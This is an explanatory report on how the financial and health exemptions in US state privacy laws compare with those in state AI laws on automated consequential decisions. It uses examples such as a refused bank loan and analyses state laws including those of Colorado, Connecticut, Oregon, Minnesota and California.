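# Sectoral exemptions in US privacy law and in state AI law

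## The laws involved and what counts as a gap

The United States has no general federal law on personal data or on decisions that software makes about people. Congress has instead passed separate laws for bank records, patient records and credit. Since 2018 a growing number of states have passed privacy laws that apply to most kinds of business, and since 2024 some have begun to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) that helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan. The state privacy laws exempt many banks, insurers and hospitals, usually on the ground that federal law already covers them. The question is whether those exemptions predict where state AI laws leave people unprotected.

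Most of these laws are relevant to a refused loan. In February 2027 a Denver resident applies to a bank for a car loan. The bank's software scores the application using a credit report, the application form and the bank's own account records. The score is too low, and the bank refuses the loan without any employee having read the file. The applicant may want a notice that software was used, a reason for the refusal, and a review by a person. Which laws, if any, require the bank to provide them?

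### Three layers of law

Federal sector laws are the oldest layer, and some govern information while others govern decisions. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 (GLBA) covers how financial institutions handle customer information. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, describes the GLBA rules as built around disclosures and opt-outs, meaning that banks tell customers how they share their data and customers may refuse some of the sharing. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) protects patient information held by "covered entities" (health plans, clearing houses and most health-care providers) and their "business associates", the contractors that handle it for them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) govern decisions and require notices after certain refusals.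 ECOA covers only credit. The FCRA also covers insurance and employment, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains, but its main notice duty applies only when the decision is based at least partly on a consumer report, the file that a credit bureau or similar agency supplies.

Comprehensive state privacy laws, which began with California's in 2018, give residents general rights over personal data that businesses hold. *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (Francis, 2025) distinguishes them from older statutes as technology neutral, broadly applicable and non-sectoral. There were 23 by November 2026, according to *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), a release from a trade association of technology companies. Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont had added theirs that year. Lists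 that include Florida, such as Byte Back's (2026), have 24. Nearly all of these laws let residents see, correct and delete their data, and most let them opt out of certain kinds of profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* (Solove, 2026) adds that a few states let residents question the result of profiling, learn the reason for a decision and have it re-evaluated if the data were wrong. These rights would help the refused applicant, but they seldom apply to banks, because all of these laws exempt financial institutions, financial data or both.

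State AI laws on decisions about people began with the act Colorado passed in 2024. They generally distinguish the developer, which makes an AI system available, from the deployer, which uses it to decide about people. They cover consequential decisions, meaning those about a person's access to, or terms for, things like work, credit, housing, insurance, health care or education. Colorado's original act regulated "high-risk" AI systems and never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), meaning software whose output is used to make or guide decisions about individuals. It starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state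 AI regulations*, described legislatures turning to narrower measures on children's use of chatbots, employers' use of AI and the prevention of catastrophes. A chatbot law does not help someone a bank has turned down, so this report focuses on the laws and bills on consequential decisions.

### What the refused applicant receives

The best protection of an applicant's right to reasons is federal and decades older than the AI laws. Under Regulation B, which implements ECOA, the bank must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the required contents of a refusal notice, which include either specific reasons or a disclosure that the applicant can ask for them. Section 1002.9(b) rules out vague reasons, such as a bare statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying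 score.

Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons for a refusal that relate to factors the system actually scored, and may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was one, the lender has to disclose it, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the application, so an applicant who moved last year may be told only "length of residence" and learn little about how the model used it.

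Because the bank relied on a credit report, section 1681m of the FCRA (text on govinfo) also requires it to notify the applicant of the refusal, disclose the credit score it used and name the agency that supplied the report. The bank must also tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it with the agency. These disclosures help if the fault is in the credit file, but they help less if it is in the bank's own account records or in the model.

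Neither statute requires the bank to disclose that a model did the scoring or gives the applicant a right to human review. The CFPB issued a circular in 2022 on refusal notices for credit decisions based on complex algorithms, but withdrew it on 12 May 2025, according to its list of withdrawn guidance. The withdrawal had a limited effect on the applicant's position because the duty to give specific reasons comes from Regulation B, not the circular. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) also points out that the withdrawal notice, which covered 67 documents, did not question the content of any of them.

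Colorado's new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers much of the rest. It lists lending as a covered decision and requires the bank to give notice that it uses such software, describe the software's role within 30 days of a refusal, explain how to correct wrong data, and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The older federal rule is arguably stricter about reasons, since the Colorado text requires an account of the software's role but does not expressly require the principal reasons for the refusal.

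### Exclusions and gaps

An exclusion is any rule that leaves an organisation, a kind of data or a use outside a law. A gap is an exclusion where no other law imposes a comparable duty. The loan example shows the difference between the two terms, which people often use interchangeably.

If Colorado's legislature had left banks out of the new act entirely, ECOA would still require specific reasons for the Denver applicant, who could also still dispute the credit report under the FCRA. The exclusion would therefore not create a gap in the right to reasons. But the applicant would lose the notice that software took part and the chance of a human review, which no federal credit law provides. Because the same exemption can leave a gap for one duty and not for another, counting exemptions does not measure how much protection people lack. Measuring that requires comparing duties one at a time for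 a particular person and decision.

A bank's GLBA duties are not comparable to the duties in a law on decisions, even though they bind the same institution towards the same customer. Lawmakers who exempt banks commonly point to the GLBA duties, but these concern the sharing of data and give a refused applicant neither a reason nor a review. Even strict enforcement of them cannot fill the gap left by exempting banks from a law on decisions.

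Even for data, the federal duties can be weaker than the state duties they displace. EPIC's *Unbridled and Underregulated* (2025) finds that the protections in GLBA and the FCRA differ from those in state privacy laws and are often less expansive. EPIC is an advocacy group for stronger privacy law, but the CFPB reached a similar view in its review of the eighteen state laws passed up to July 2024. It found that the exemptions often leave people without the right to have a bank correct or delete outdated information, and without the requirement that a company get consent before it collects especially sensitive data.

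Federal law does not generally force states to create these exemptions. Haubold and Khoo (2025) note in *Managing Expectations* that GLBA sets a floor and lets states impose stricter duties on financial institutions, so it does not preempt (displace) those stricter state laws. A state that exempts banks from its privacy law has therefore usually chosen to. Some exclusions are not based on a federal statute. Haubold and Khoo give the example of a Colorado amendment on minors' data, which requires consent before a company collects a child's precise location but exempts apps run by ski area operators. The wording they quote does not refer to another law that would protect the child instead.

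A person can also lack protection without any exemption. Most states have no AI law that covers lending decisions. A loan applicant there has no more right to human review than one in a state that passed such a law and exempted banks, but an exemption isn't the reason. These states are therefore not evidence for or against exemptions.

### Three versions of the prediction

There are decent reasons to expect privacy exemptions to carry over into AI law. Privacy Daily's *AI 'Not The Wild West' But Regulatory Uncertainty Reigns, Say Lawyers* (2025) quotes lawyers who saw state lawmakers following up their privacy laws with bills on consequential decisions. Some of the same experts work in both fields. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that tracks state privacy legislation, reviewed the main AI bills of 2023 and 2024 and helped convene a working group of AI policymakers from several states.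 The statutes can also share wording. Colorado's 2026 act takes its definition of personal data, and the core of its definition of a consumer, directly from the state's privacy law.

However, the usual argument for exempting banks from privacy laws is that GLBA already regulates what they do with data. That argument does not justify copying the exemption into a law on consequential decisions, which regulates something else. A drafter who wanted to exempt banks from such a law would have to look to ECOA and the FCRA for equivalent regulation.

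"Privacy exemptions predict AI exemptions" could mean at least three things, and evidence for one may tell against another.

The sector version predicts that AI laws exempt the same industries as privacy laws, chiefly banks, insurers and health-care providers. It would be wrong if AI laws regularly covered lenders, for example, in states whose privacy laws exempt them. If AI laws exempted nearly every industry, a match with the privacy laws would be very weak evidence for the prediction. Colorado is already a mixed case, because its 2026 act covers lending but not most decisions by hospitals. One state is not enough to settle the question, but similar splits in several states would mean that the prediction holds for some industries and not for others.

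Under the form version, AI laws use the same kind of clause as privacy laws. An entity-level exemption exempts a whole organisation because of the type of organisation it is. A data-level exemption exempts only certain data, so the organisation stays covered for the rest. A conditional exemption treats an organisation as complying if it is subject to, or obeys, another law that the clause names. A definitional exclusion leaves out a use or technology through the wording of a definition. If an AI law exempts a bank as an entity, the bank is also exempt when it uses software to screen job applicants, whom neither GLBA nor ECOA protects. A narrower clause can leave the hiring software covered. It would count against the form version, but not the sector version, if AI laws left out the same industries by a different route, for instance with a conditional exemption where the state's privacy law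 has an entity-level one.

The state version holds that states with broader exemptions in their privacy laws also write broader exemptions into their AI laws. A state that exempts banks entirely from its privacy law but covers them in its AI law would count against it, as would a state that does the reverse. The sector version could be true and the state version false if every state exempted hospitals from its AI law regardless of what its privacy law did.

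It is also the hardest version to test, because few states have enacted AI laws on consequential decisions and a handful of cases cannot establish a correlation. Including bills adds cases, but a failed bill shows what its sponsor wanted, not what the legislature would have accepted. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* reports that the state's 2024 act had conditional exemptions for some federally regulated entities and that the 2026 act eliminated them, although the new text still has clauses for insurers and health-care bodies. The two acts therefore have to count as separate observations. If Colorado's privacy exemptions stayed much the same in the meantime, they cannot explain why its AI exemptions changed.

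## Entity-level and data-level exemptions in state privacy laws

According to Solove, all state privacy laws exempt data that federal statutes such as HIPAA and GLBA cover, so every state with such a law has at least a data-level exemption. States differ in whether they also exempt the organisations that hold the data, and in which organisations they exempt. A chart of these laws may therefore list a "GLBA exemption" for two states even though a bank can ignore the law entirely in one, which exempts the bank itself, and has to answer requests from its website visitors in the other, which exempts only some of its data.

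### The wording of the two clauses

Connecticut has used both kinds of exemption for financial institutions. Until 1 July 2026, the state's privacy act did not apply to any "financial institution or data subject to Title V of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act". Title V covers customer information. The words "financial institution" made this an entity-level exemption. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) removed those words and moved the clause from the list of exempt organisations to the list of exempt information. The clause is now a data-level exemption for "data subject to Title V".

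The words "or data" in the old clause created a data-level exemption, and most states that exempt financial institutions have both entity-level and data-level exemptions. The law firm Orrick explains the purpose of the data-level exemption in *Where is the GLBA Entity-Level Exemption?* (2025). A service provider that handles customer records for a bank may not be a financial institution itself. When someone asks the provider for a copy of their data, it can leave out the bank's customer information, but the state law still covers the rest of its records.

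HIPAA exemptions also divide into entity-level and data-level. Connecticut's act does not apply to any "covered entity or business associate", so hospitals there are fully exempt, and the 2025 amendments did not change this. Oregon's act (Oregon Revised Statutes 646A.572) exempts "protected health information" that a covered entity or business associate processes in accordance with HIPAA. Protected health information is, roughly, information that identifies a patient or plan member and relates to their health, their care or payment for it. An Oregon hospital must follow the state law for all other information it holds about people.

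Small differences in wording can change what a data-level clause exempts. Oregon exempts information that a business handles "under and in accordance with" GLBA, so a lender that shared customer data in breach of GLBA would lose the state exemption for that sharing. Connecticut exempts data that GLBA covers, whether or not the lender obeys GLBA. Oregon also refers to the federal law as it stood on 1 January 2024, while Connecticut follows it "as amended from time to time". If Congress narrowed GLBA, more data would automatically come under Connecticut's privacy act, but Oregon's exemption would stay the same until the legislature updated it.

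### Financial institutions and their affiliates

GLBA defines a financial institution by its activities, not by whether it has a bank charter. According to Orrick, a company meets the definition if it engages in activities that are financial in nature, or incidental to such activities, as described in the Bank Holding Company Act and its regulations. Many businesses that take no deposits meet this test. In testimony on Oregon's privacy bill, OFSA, a trade group of consumer lenders, told legislators that the GLBA definition includes its members.

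The definition also covers some businesses that few customers would call financial. Kim (2025), in *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*, describes a concern that payday lenders and car dealerships were escaping state privacy laws through the GLBA exemption, contrary to lawmakers' intent. A dealership can be a financial institution because it provides or arranges loans for buyers. An entity-level exemption, by its plain wording, would also cover the dealership's repair records, test-drive bookings and marketing lists, which have little to do with lending.

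States differ in how they treat a bank's affiliates, meaning companies under common ownership or control with the bank. Montana's original clause, as Orrick quotes it, exempted a financial institution "or an affiliate of a financial institution". The quoted words don't limit what the affiliate does, so a sister company in another trade could at least argue that it was exempt. Oregon exempts a bank's affiliate or subsidiary only if it is "only and directly engaged in financial activities". The Vermont Legislature's *S.71 House proposal of amendment* would exempt an affiliate "principally engaged" in financial activities. A subsidiary that mostly makes car loans but also sells advertising would probably be exempt under Vermont's proposed wording but covered by Oregon's law.

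Connecticut's new clause is the strictest of these. It uses Oregon's "only and directly" test and also requires that a banking regulator regulate and examine the company, and that the company have a programme for complying with that regulator's personal data requirements. The wording leaves some doubt about whether these added conditions apply to the bank itself or only to its affiliates. This may not matter much for an ordinary bank, which would usually meet them, but an affiliate that no banking regulator examines would not.

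### Business associates

Entity-level exemptions create a similar problem with HIPAA contractors, and the gap between the data HIPAA covers and the data the state exempts can be much larger. An article in a publication of the Health Care Compliance Association (HCCA) describes a hypothetical technology company with 10,000 customers, one of which is a covered entity. The company is a business associate because it handles patient information for that customer, and HIPAA binds it only for that customer's data. Yet under the plain language of state laws with entity-level exemptions, the company is exempt for all 10,000 customers.

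According to the article, legislatures probably did not appreciate this, and a court or regulator might limit the exemption to the company's HIPAA work despite the text. It adds that a cautious company may prefer to act as if the exemption were that narrow. The text favours the company, but its position is uncertain because no such ruling appears in the article.

The Future of Privacy Forum reports in *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) that Vermont's new law exempts HIPAA covered entities and business associates but does not fully exempt "hybrid entities". A hybrid entity is an organisation, such as a university with a clinic, that has designated its health-care components so that the HIPAA rules apply mainly to them.

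### Why credit-report exemptions follow the data

State privacy laws are more uniform on the FCRA. They exempt activity that the FCRA regulates but still cover the organisation's other activity. Connecticut's clause covers credit bureaus, the firms that supply them with data and the users of their reports when they collect, sell or use information bearing on a person's creditworthiness, character or reputation. The exemption applies "only to the extent" that the FCRA regulates and authorises the activity. Oregon exempts much the same activity if the business carries it out "strictly in accordance with" the FCRA, and the Vermont House text uses the same phrase.

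The FCRA exemption is narrower because the FCRA applies to an activity that almost any business may engage in. GLBA and HIPAA apply to kinds of organisation, so a state can simply exempt a "financial institution" or "covered entity". Under the FCRA, a landlord who checks a prospective tenant's credit report is a user of a consumer report, as is an employer who orders a background report on a job applicant. If a state exempted every organisation with duties under the FCRA, it would exempt most landlords and large employers along with the credit bureaus. The narrower exemption also means that a credit bureau with a separate business in marketing lists has to follow state law for the lists.

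### One bank under each kind of law

Suppose a bank holds three kinds of data: loan files, with application forms, income records, credit reports and repayment histories; records of the pages people view on its website and the devices they use; and a marketing list, bought from a data broker, with the names, addresses and estimated incomes of potential credit card customers. The bank is large enough to meet the size thresholds of any state privacy law. A person writes to the bank asking for a copy of everything it holds about them and asking it to delete the data.

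Under an entity-level law, such as the one that takes effect in Oklahoma on 1 January 2027, the bank can refuse the whole request, even if GLBA does not apply to the marketing list. WilmerHale's *Oklahoma Enacts Nation's Twentieth State Comprehensive Privacy Law* confirms that the act exempts financial institutions subject to GLBA, and contrasts this with California's "information-level" exemption. The person could still ask the data broker to delete its copy, unless the broker is also exempt, but the bank could keep the copy it bought.

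California's law is the clearest example of a data-level exemption, and it requires the bank to sort its records before it can answer. The exemption covers "nonpublic personal information", GLBA's term for financial information that identifies a person and is not publicly available. According to Orrick, information can qualify if the consumer provides it to get a financial product, if it results from a transaction involving such a product, or if the institution otherwise obtains it in connection with providing one.

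The loan files are exempt on all three grounds, and the credit reports inside them may also be exempt under the FCRA clause. However, California's GLBA exemption does not extend to the right to sue after a data breach, so a borrower whose loan file leaks may still have a claim under state law.

Most of the bank's marketing list falls outside the exemption because people who have never dealt with the bank have given it no information, made no transaction with it and received no product from it. The bank would have to let them see their records, have them deleted and opt out of the sale of those records.

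The browsing data is harder to classify. When a customer logs in to check a loan balance, the record of the visit comes from providing a financial service and is probably exempt. A visitor who reads a page about mortgage rates and never applies has not received a service, so that record is probably covered by the state law. If another visitor reads the page and later applies, and the bank links the two records, the bank could argue that it holds the earlier browsing data in connection with a financial product. The definition gives that argument some support, so the bank may have to classify the same kind of record differently for different people.

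According to Orrick, financial institutions responded to California's privacy law by mapping the data they held, identifying which of it came from providing a financial product, and building a process for answering requests about the rest. An entity-level exemption saves a bank the expense of this work, but it also leaves people with no state right to access or delete the bank's marketing and website data about them.

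The two laws differ much less for the refused loan applicant. The scoring software used the application form, the bank's account records and the credit report, all of which are exempt data in California. Even a marketing record would probably become exempt if the bank bought it to assess the application. A data-level exemption therefore leaves a bank's marketing subject to state privacy law but excludes most of its lending. An AI law that copied the data-level clause word for word could exclude nearly as many loan decisions as a law that exempted banks by name.

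Under state privacy law, the choice between an entity-level and a data-level exemption affects a bank's hiring software only in California. HCCA notes that every other state's law does not cover personal data from employment and commercial contexts. The Oregon and Connecticut laws exclude this data through separate clauses on employees and job applicants, which apply to all employers and are unrelated to GLBA or HIPAA.

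### A hospital and a health app

A hospital also holds data unrelated to patient care. HCCA's examples are a gift shop's customer records and a parking system that stores visitors' phone numbers and licence plates. Connecticut and Texas exempt covered entities as organisations, so their privacy laws apply to none of this data. Colorado and Oregon exempt the patient records but not the parking records.

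Data from the hospital's website is again difficult to classify. If a patient logs in to the hospital's portal, the resulting data identifies them as a patient, so HIPAA protects it and the state exemption applies. A record that someone visited the hospital's home page is not patient information, and a state with a data-level exemption would regulate it. Cases in between are uncertain, such as when a visitor reads about a particular illness or searches for a cancer specialist. Federal guidance originally suggested that HIPAA covered such visits, but a federal court in Texas vacated that part of the guidance. HCCA advises hospitals to try to comply with both HIPAA and state law in uncertain cases, because federal and state regulators might each claim authority over the data.

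Many hospitals can also be exempt from these laws because they are non-profits. California generally exempts non-profits, unless one controls or is controlled by a covered for-profit business and shares its branding. A non-profit hospital there may therefore be exempt as an organisation, even though California's HIPAA clause exempts only data. Colorado, Delaware, Maryland, Minnesota and Oregon have no general exemption for non-profits, so their data-level clauses matter more to hospitals.

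HIPAA exemptions usually don't cover health apps that people download for themselves, such as apps for recording sleep or menstrual cycles. If the company is neither a covered entity nor a contractor for one, no HIPAA exemption applies to it in any state. If it also meets the size thresholds of a state's privacy law, its users have the right under that law to access and delete their data. In Texas, for example, a person may have state privacy rights over a sleep record in an app but not over a hospital's record of their parking.

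If the maker of a heart rate app contracts with a hospital to monitor some of its patients, the company becomes a business associate under HIPAA. In a state with an entity-level exemption, the wording of the law then exempts the whole company, including its dealings with users who have no connection to the hospital. In a state with a data-level exemption, only the hospital's patient information is exempt, so HIPAA could protect a patient's heart rate reading while the state privacy law protects the same reading from someone who downloaded the app independently. Under an entity-level exemption, that second person might have neither protection.

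Some states have health data laws that reduce this problem. Washington's My Health My Data Act and a similar Nevada law have no entity-level exemption for HIPAA organisations. HCCA still expects them to have little effect on hospitals, because almost all the health data a hospital holds is exempt patient information. They could matter more to the app company, since its independent users' data is not HIPAA data. Vermont's bill would instead exempt some small providers. The House text exempts health-care providers that are not covered entities if they keep all their patient information to HIPAA's standards.

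### Four states narrow the exemption for finance

California's privacy law has never exempted financial institutions as organisations, and for several years it was the only state privacy law without that exemption. Oregon's bill as introduced had an entity-level exemption for all GLBA financial institutions, according to OFSA, which wanted to keep it, but the legislature passed a narrower one in 2023. Mayer Brown's *Oregon Passes Privacy Law With Narrow Financial Institution Exemption* (2023) contrasts Oregon's exemption with the full exemption in every other state privacy law except California's.

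Oregon's act, in operation since 1 July 2024, takes its definition of "financial institution" from the state's banking law, *ORS 706.008*, which covers insured banks, credit unions and certain foreign banking institutions. The act wholly exempts these institutions and their purely financial affiliates, as well as insurers, insurance agents and licensed administrators of insurance plans. Companies that lend without taking deposits do not get the blanket exemption they would have in other states, but their GLBA data is still exempt. For licensed consumer finance companies, the act also exempts information that is mixed with GLBA data and indistinguishable from it, if the companies treat that information as GLBA requires.

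Minnesota's law took effect on 31 July 2025 with a data-level exemption for GLBA data. Like Oregon, Minnesota started with a narrow exemption instead of narrowing a broader one later. Orrick also describes a clause for certain institutions that the state licenses or regulates, including mortgage originators, money transmitters and student loan servicers. Orrick calls this an entity-level exemption, but as described, it extends the data exemption to information that originates from these firms' GLBA data or is mixed with it.

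Montana and Connecticut each removed an entity-level exemption. Montana's Senate Bill 297, enacted in May 2025, removed the state privacy act's exemption for a "financial institution or an affiliate of a financial institution" with effect from 1 October 2025. It also lowered the act's main size threshold from 50,000 residents to 25,000, which brought in smaller companies.

Sources disagree about how this affected Montana's banks. Orrick says the state now has only a data-level exemption. The title of an alert from RMAI, a trade association for the debt-buying and collection industry, describes the amendment as removing the exemption for non-banks, which implies that banks kept theirs. The alert, *Connecticut Privacy Act Amended*, is probably more reliable on this point. Orrick also describes Connecticut's change as a switch to a data-level exemption, but omits the new exemptions for banks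 and insurers in the text of that act.

The Connecticut amendments, which the governor signed on 25 June 2025, took effect on 1 July 2026. Orrick's date of October 2025 is wrong for these provisions. The state's attorney general had asked for the change in two successive reports on enforcement. In place of the general GLBA exemption, the legislature wrote entity-level exemptions for:

- insurers, their affiliates, health carriers and insurance agents;
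- banks and credit unions, with the affiliates described above;
- broker-dealers, investment advisers and their agents, if the state Department of Banking or the federal Securities and Exchange Commission regulates them.

RMAI describes the new exemption as one for banks and credit unions, which is right for lenders but leaves out the insurance and investment firms that are also exempt. The exemption does not cover payday lenders or car dealerships, so they must now follow the act for data outside GLBA. They will often meet its threshold, because the amended act applies to any business that handles consumers' sensitive data, unless it does so solely to complete a payment.

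Vermont adopted much the same design in 2026, exempting GLBA data, chartered banks and credit unions, their mainly financial affiliates, and insurers. FPF describes this as part of a recent trend towards exempting specific financial entities instead of everyone under GLBA. The trend has had only a modest effect on large institutions. Banks and insurers kept their entity-level exemptions in Oregon, Connecticut and Vermont, and the change mainly burdened non-bank lenders. Oklahoma, Alabama and Louisiana did not follow the trend, and their first privacy laws, passed in 2026, contain the older, broad exemption.

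### The count in late 2026

Published counts differ partly because they cover different laws. Foley's *U.S. State Comprehensive Consumer Data Privacy Law Comparison* (2026) includes Florida, whose act applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that also run certain businesses, such as large app stores. HCCA leaves Florida out for that reason. The count here also excludes Florida and uses the 23 states that Jones reported in November 2026.

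Orrick's 2025 guide lists California, Connecticut, Minnesota, Montana and Oregon as the five states without a broad entity-level GLBA exemption. The other 14 of the 19 laws had one, and Oklahoma's law brought the count to 15 of 20 in early 2026. Privacy World's *Oklahoma's New Privacy Law Sweeps In* (2026), a blog post from March, counts 21 laws, presumably including Florida's, and lists only California, Minnesota and Montana as lacking an entity-level exemption. Leaving out Connecticut and Oregon isn't exactly a mistake, because Connecticut's old clause was still in force in March and Oregon does exempt banks as entities. States that exempt banks but not payday lenders don't fit well in a chart with only two columns.

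Morgan Lewis' *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws* (2026) reports that all four 2026 laws exempt entities under GLBA. This is accurate for Alabama, Louisiana and Oklahoma but too broad for Vermont. With that correction, 17 of the 23 laws exempt GLBA financial institutions generally. Of the other six, California has only a data-level exemption, while Connecticut, Oregon and Vermont combine a data-level exemption with entity-level exemptions for banks and insurers. Minnesota has its additional clause for state-regulated firms. RMAI's reading would group Montana with Connecticut, while Orrick's would group it with California.

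The HIPAA count is less disputed. HCCA's chart, current to December 2025, lists 12 states that exempt covered entities and business associates as organisations and seven that exempt only their protected health information. Privacy World names the same seven. California exempts health-care providers only to the extent that they handle patient information as HIPAA or a state medical privacy law would require, and HCCA sensibly classes this exemption as data-level. All four 2026 laws exempt HIPAA entities, with Vermont's qualification for hybrid ones, so the total is 16 states with entity-level exemptions and seven with data-level exemptions.

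| Financial institutions (GLBA) | Health organisations (HIPAA) | States | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exempt as entities | Exempt as entities | Alabama, Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Louisiana, Nebraska, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, Virginia | 13 |
| All exempt as entities | Only data exempt | Colorado, Delaware, Maryland, New Jersey | 4 |
| Only data exempt, or only some institutions exempt as entities | Exempt as entities | Connecticut, Montana, Vermont | 3 |
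| Only data exempt, or only some institutions exempt as entities | Only data exempt | California, Minnesota, Oregon | 3 |

These figures include enacted laws that are not yet in force. Louisiana's and Oklahoma's take effect on 1 January 2027, Alabama's on 1 May 2027 and Vermont's on 1 January 2028. Among the 19 laws already in force, 14 exempt financial institutions generally and 12 exempt HIPAA entities. The figures assume that the 2026 amendments in Delaware, Maryland and New Hampshire did not change these exemptions. Jones describes the amendments as adding requirements on matters such as data brokers and sensitive information. According to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026), the Delaware changes include lower size thresholds and impact assessments for profiling that leads to significant automated decisions.

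If the state version of the prediction is right, the 13 states in the table's top row should write the broadest AI exemptions and California the narrowest. The seven states that treat finance and health differently provide a better test, because a general preference for light regulation would not explain a difference between the two sectors. If the privacy law is the source of a state's AI exemptions, its AI law should show the same difference.

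Colorado is one of the seven, and its privacy act exempts financial institutions as a whole but exempts only data in health care. Orrick's list of states without the broad GLBA exemption omits Colorado, while HCCA and Privacy World both list it among states without an entity-level HIPAA exemption. An AI law modelled on the privacy act would exempt banks and cover hospitals for everything except patient data. Colorado's 2026 AI act, with its mixed treatment of lenders and hospitals, does nearly the opposite.

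## Automated-decision rules written inside privacy laws

Colorado's 2026 AI act is a separate statute, so its drafters had to choose which lenders and hospitals to exempt. A legislature that puts a rule on automated decisions inside its privacy law does not have to make that choice, because the privacy law's scope clause, which sets out what the law covers, also governs that rule. An exemption written with a bank's customer records in mind then also exempts the bank's credit-scoring software.

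Many state privacy laws already let people opt out of profiling that contributes to automated decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Privacy laws usually use that phrase for roughly what AI laws call consequential decisions.

### How the profiling right inherits the exemptions

Minnesota's *325M.14 Consumer Personal Data Rights* gives residents the right to opt out of profiling "in furtherance of automated decisions" that have certain effects. *325M.11 Definitions* (2024) limits these to decisions that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment opportunities, health care, or access to essential goods or services. Under these two sections alone, a loan applicant could opt out of a bank's scoring software.

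Minnesota Legislature's *325M.12 Scope; Exclusions* exempts 21 listed groups of entities, activities and information from sections 325M.10 to 325M.21, which include the profiling right in section 325M.14. The exempt groups include state and federally chartered banks and credit unions, their affiliates that are principally engaged in financial activities, and insurers and the people who sell insurance. The act names lending and insurance as covered decisions but excludes the companies that make a large share of them.

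Minnesota exempts banks and insurers by name, much as Connecticut, Oregon and Vermont do, but it has no entity-level GLBA exemption for financial institutions in general. Charts from Orrick and Privacy World both list it among the states without one, so the exemption for banks is easy to miss.

An online lender without a bank charter is not on the list of exempt companies, so the act covers it, but most of its loan decisions are still outside the act. The scope clause excludes personal data that a company processes in compliance with GLBA, and credit reports used as the FCRA authorises. Software that scores an application form, a repayment history and a credit report therefore uses no data that the act covers.

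The profiling right is also weaker for jobs than the list of decisions suggests. In *New Minnesota law creates stronger privacy protections for residents* (2025), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, the act's sponsor says the law deals with scores that affect "our access to jobs, housing, education". But the act's definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting in an employment context, and its scope clause excludes data about job applicants that a business uses solely in that context. The right therefore presumably does not cover an applicant whom screening software rejects. The words "employment opportunities" might still apply to a company that decides whom to approach about a vacancy by scoring people who have not applied.

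An automated-decision rule written into a privacy law usually inherits that law's exemptions, so the sector, form and state versions of the prediction are almost automatically true. Minnesota's profiling right, for example, leaves out the same industries as the state's privacy law, through the same clauses, because it is part of that law. Such rules are good evidence of where people lack protection, but poor evidence of what a legislature would choose if it drafted an AI law from scratch.

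### Minnesota's right to question a result

Minnesota's privacy law goes further than the usual opt-out, with an addition that Perkins Coie in 2024 described as unique. A person whose data a company has profiled for a significant decision may question the result and learn the reason for it. If feasible, the company must also explain what the person could have done to get a different decision and what they could do in future. The person may review the data used and, if the decision was based on inaccurate data, have the data corrected and the decision re-evaluated.

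The right to question is worded more broadly than the opt-out in one respect. It applies to profiling for "decisions", whereas the opt-out applies to profiling for "automated decisions". The right to question should therefore cover a score that an employee consulted before deciding, which the opt-out may not cover.

The company has 45 days to respond and can extend this once by another 45. It does not have to reveal a trade secret. If it refuses, the person can appeal to the company and then complain to the attorney general, who alone enforces the act. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office has published a form letter, the *MCDPA Template Letter*, for requesting a full explanation of the reasons and a copy of the data.

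If it applied to banks, this right would require a bank that refused a Minnesota customer to explain what would have changed the outcome, and to decide again once the data were corrected. The scope clause exempts the bank, and ECOA and the FCRA do not impose either duty, so the customer has neither protection. ECOA does still require the bank to give its reasons for the refusal.

The right is more useful against a company that bases its decisions on its own records. A tenant turned down by a very large landlord could use it, except where the landlord relied on a tenant-screening report in the way the FCRA authorises. The act would normally apply only to landlords that handle the data of at least 100,000 Minnesotans, so it would not help most tenants.

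### What California's regulations require

California's privacy act directs the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) to write regulations on people's rights to opt out of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and to get information about it. The agency's board adopted the regulations in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

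A business must give notice before it uses the technology. According to National Law Review, the notice must include the specific purpose, the kinds of data the technology processes, how much the decision depends on its output, and the alternative for someone who opts out. The business must offer at least two ways to opt out. If a person asks, it must also explain the technology's logic and the outcome for that person, though it may withhold trade secrets.

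Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* explains that a business does not have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. It also does not have to offer the opt-out for admissions, hiring or the assignment of work, as long as the use does not result in unlawful discrimination. The notice requirement and the right to an explanation still apply in both cases.

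The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply their rules on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) only to technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The technology is not covered if a person who can interpret the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* notes that the final version is narrower than the Colorado Privacy Act, which also governs processing that humans review or take part in.

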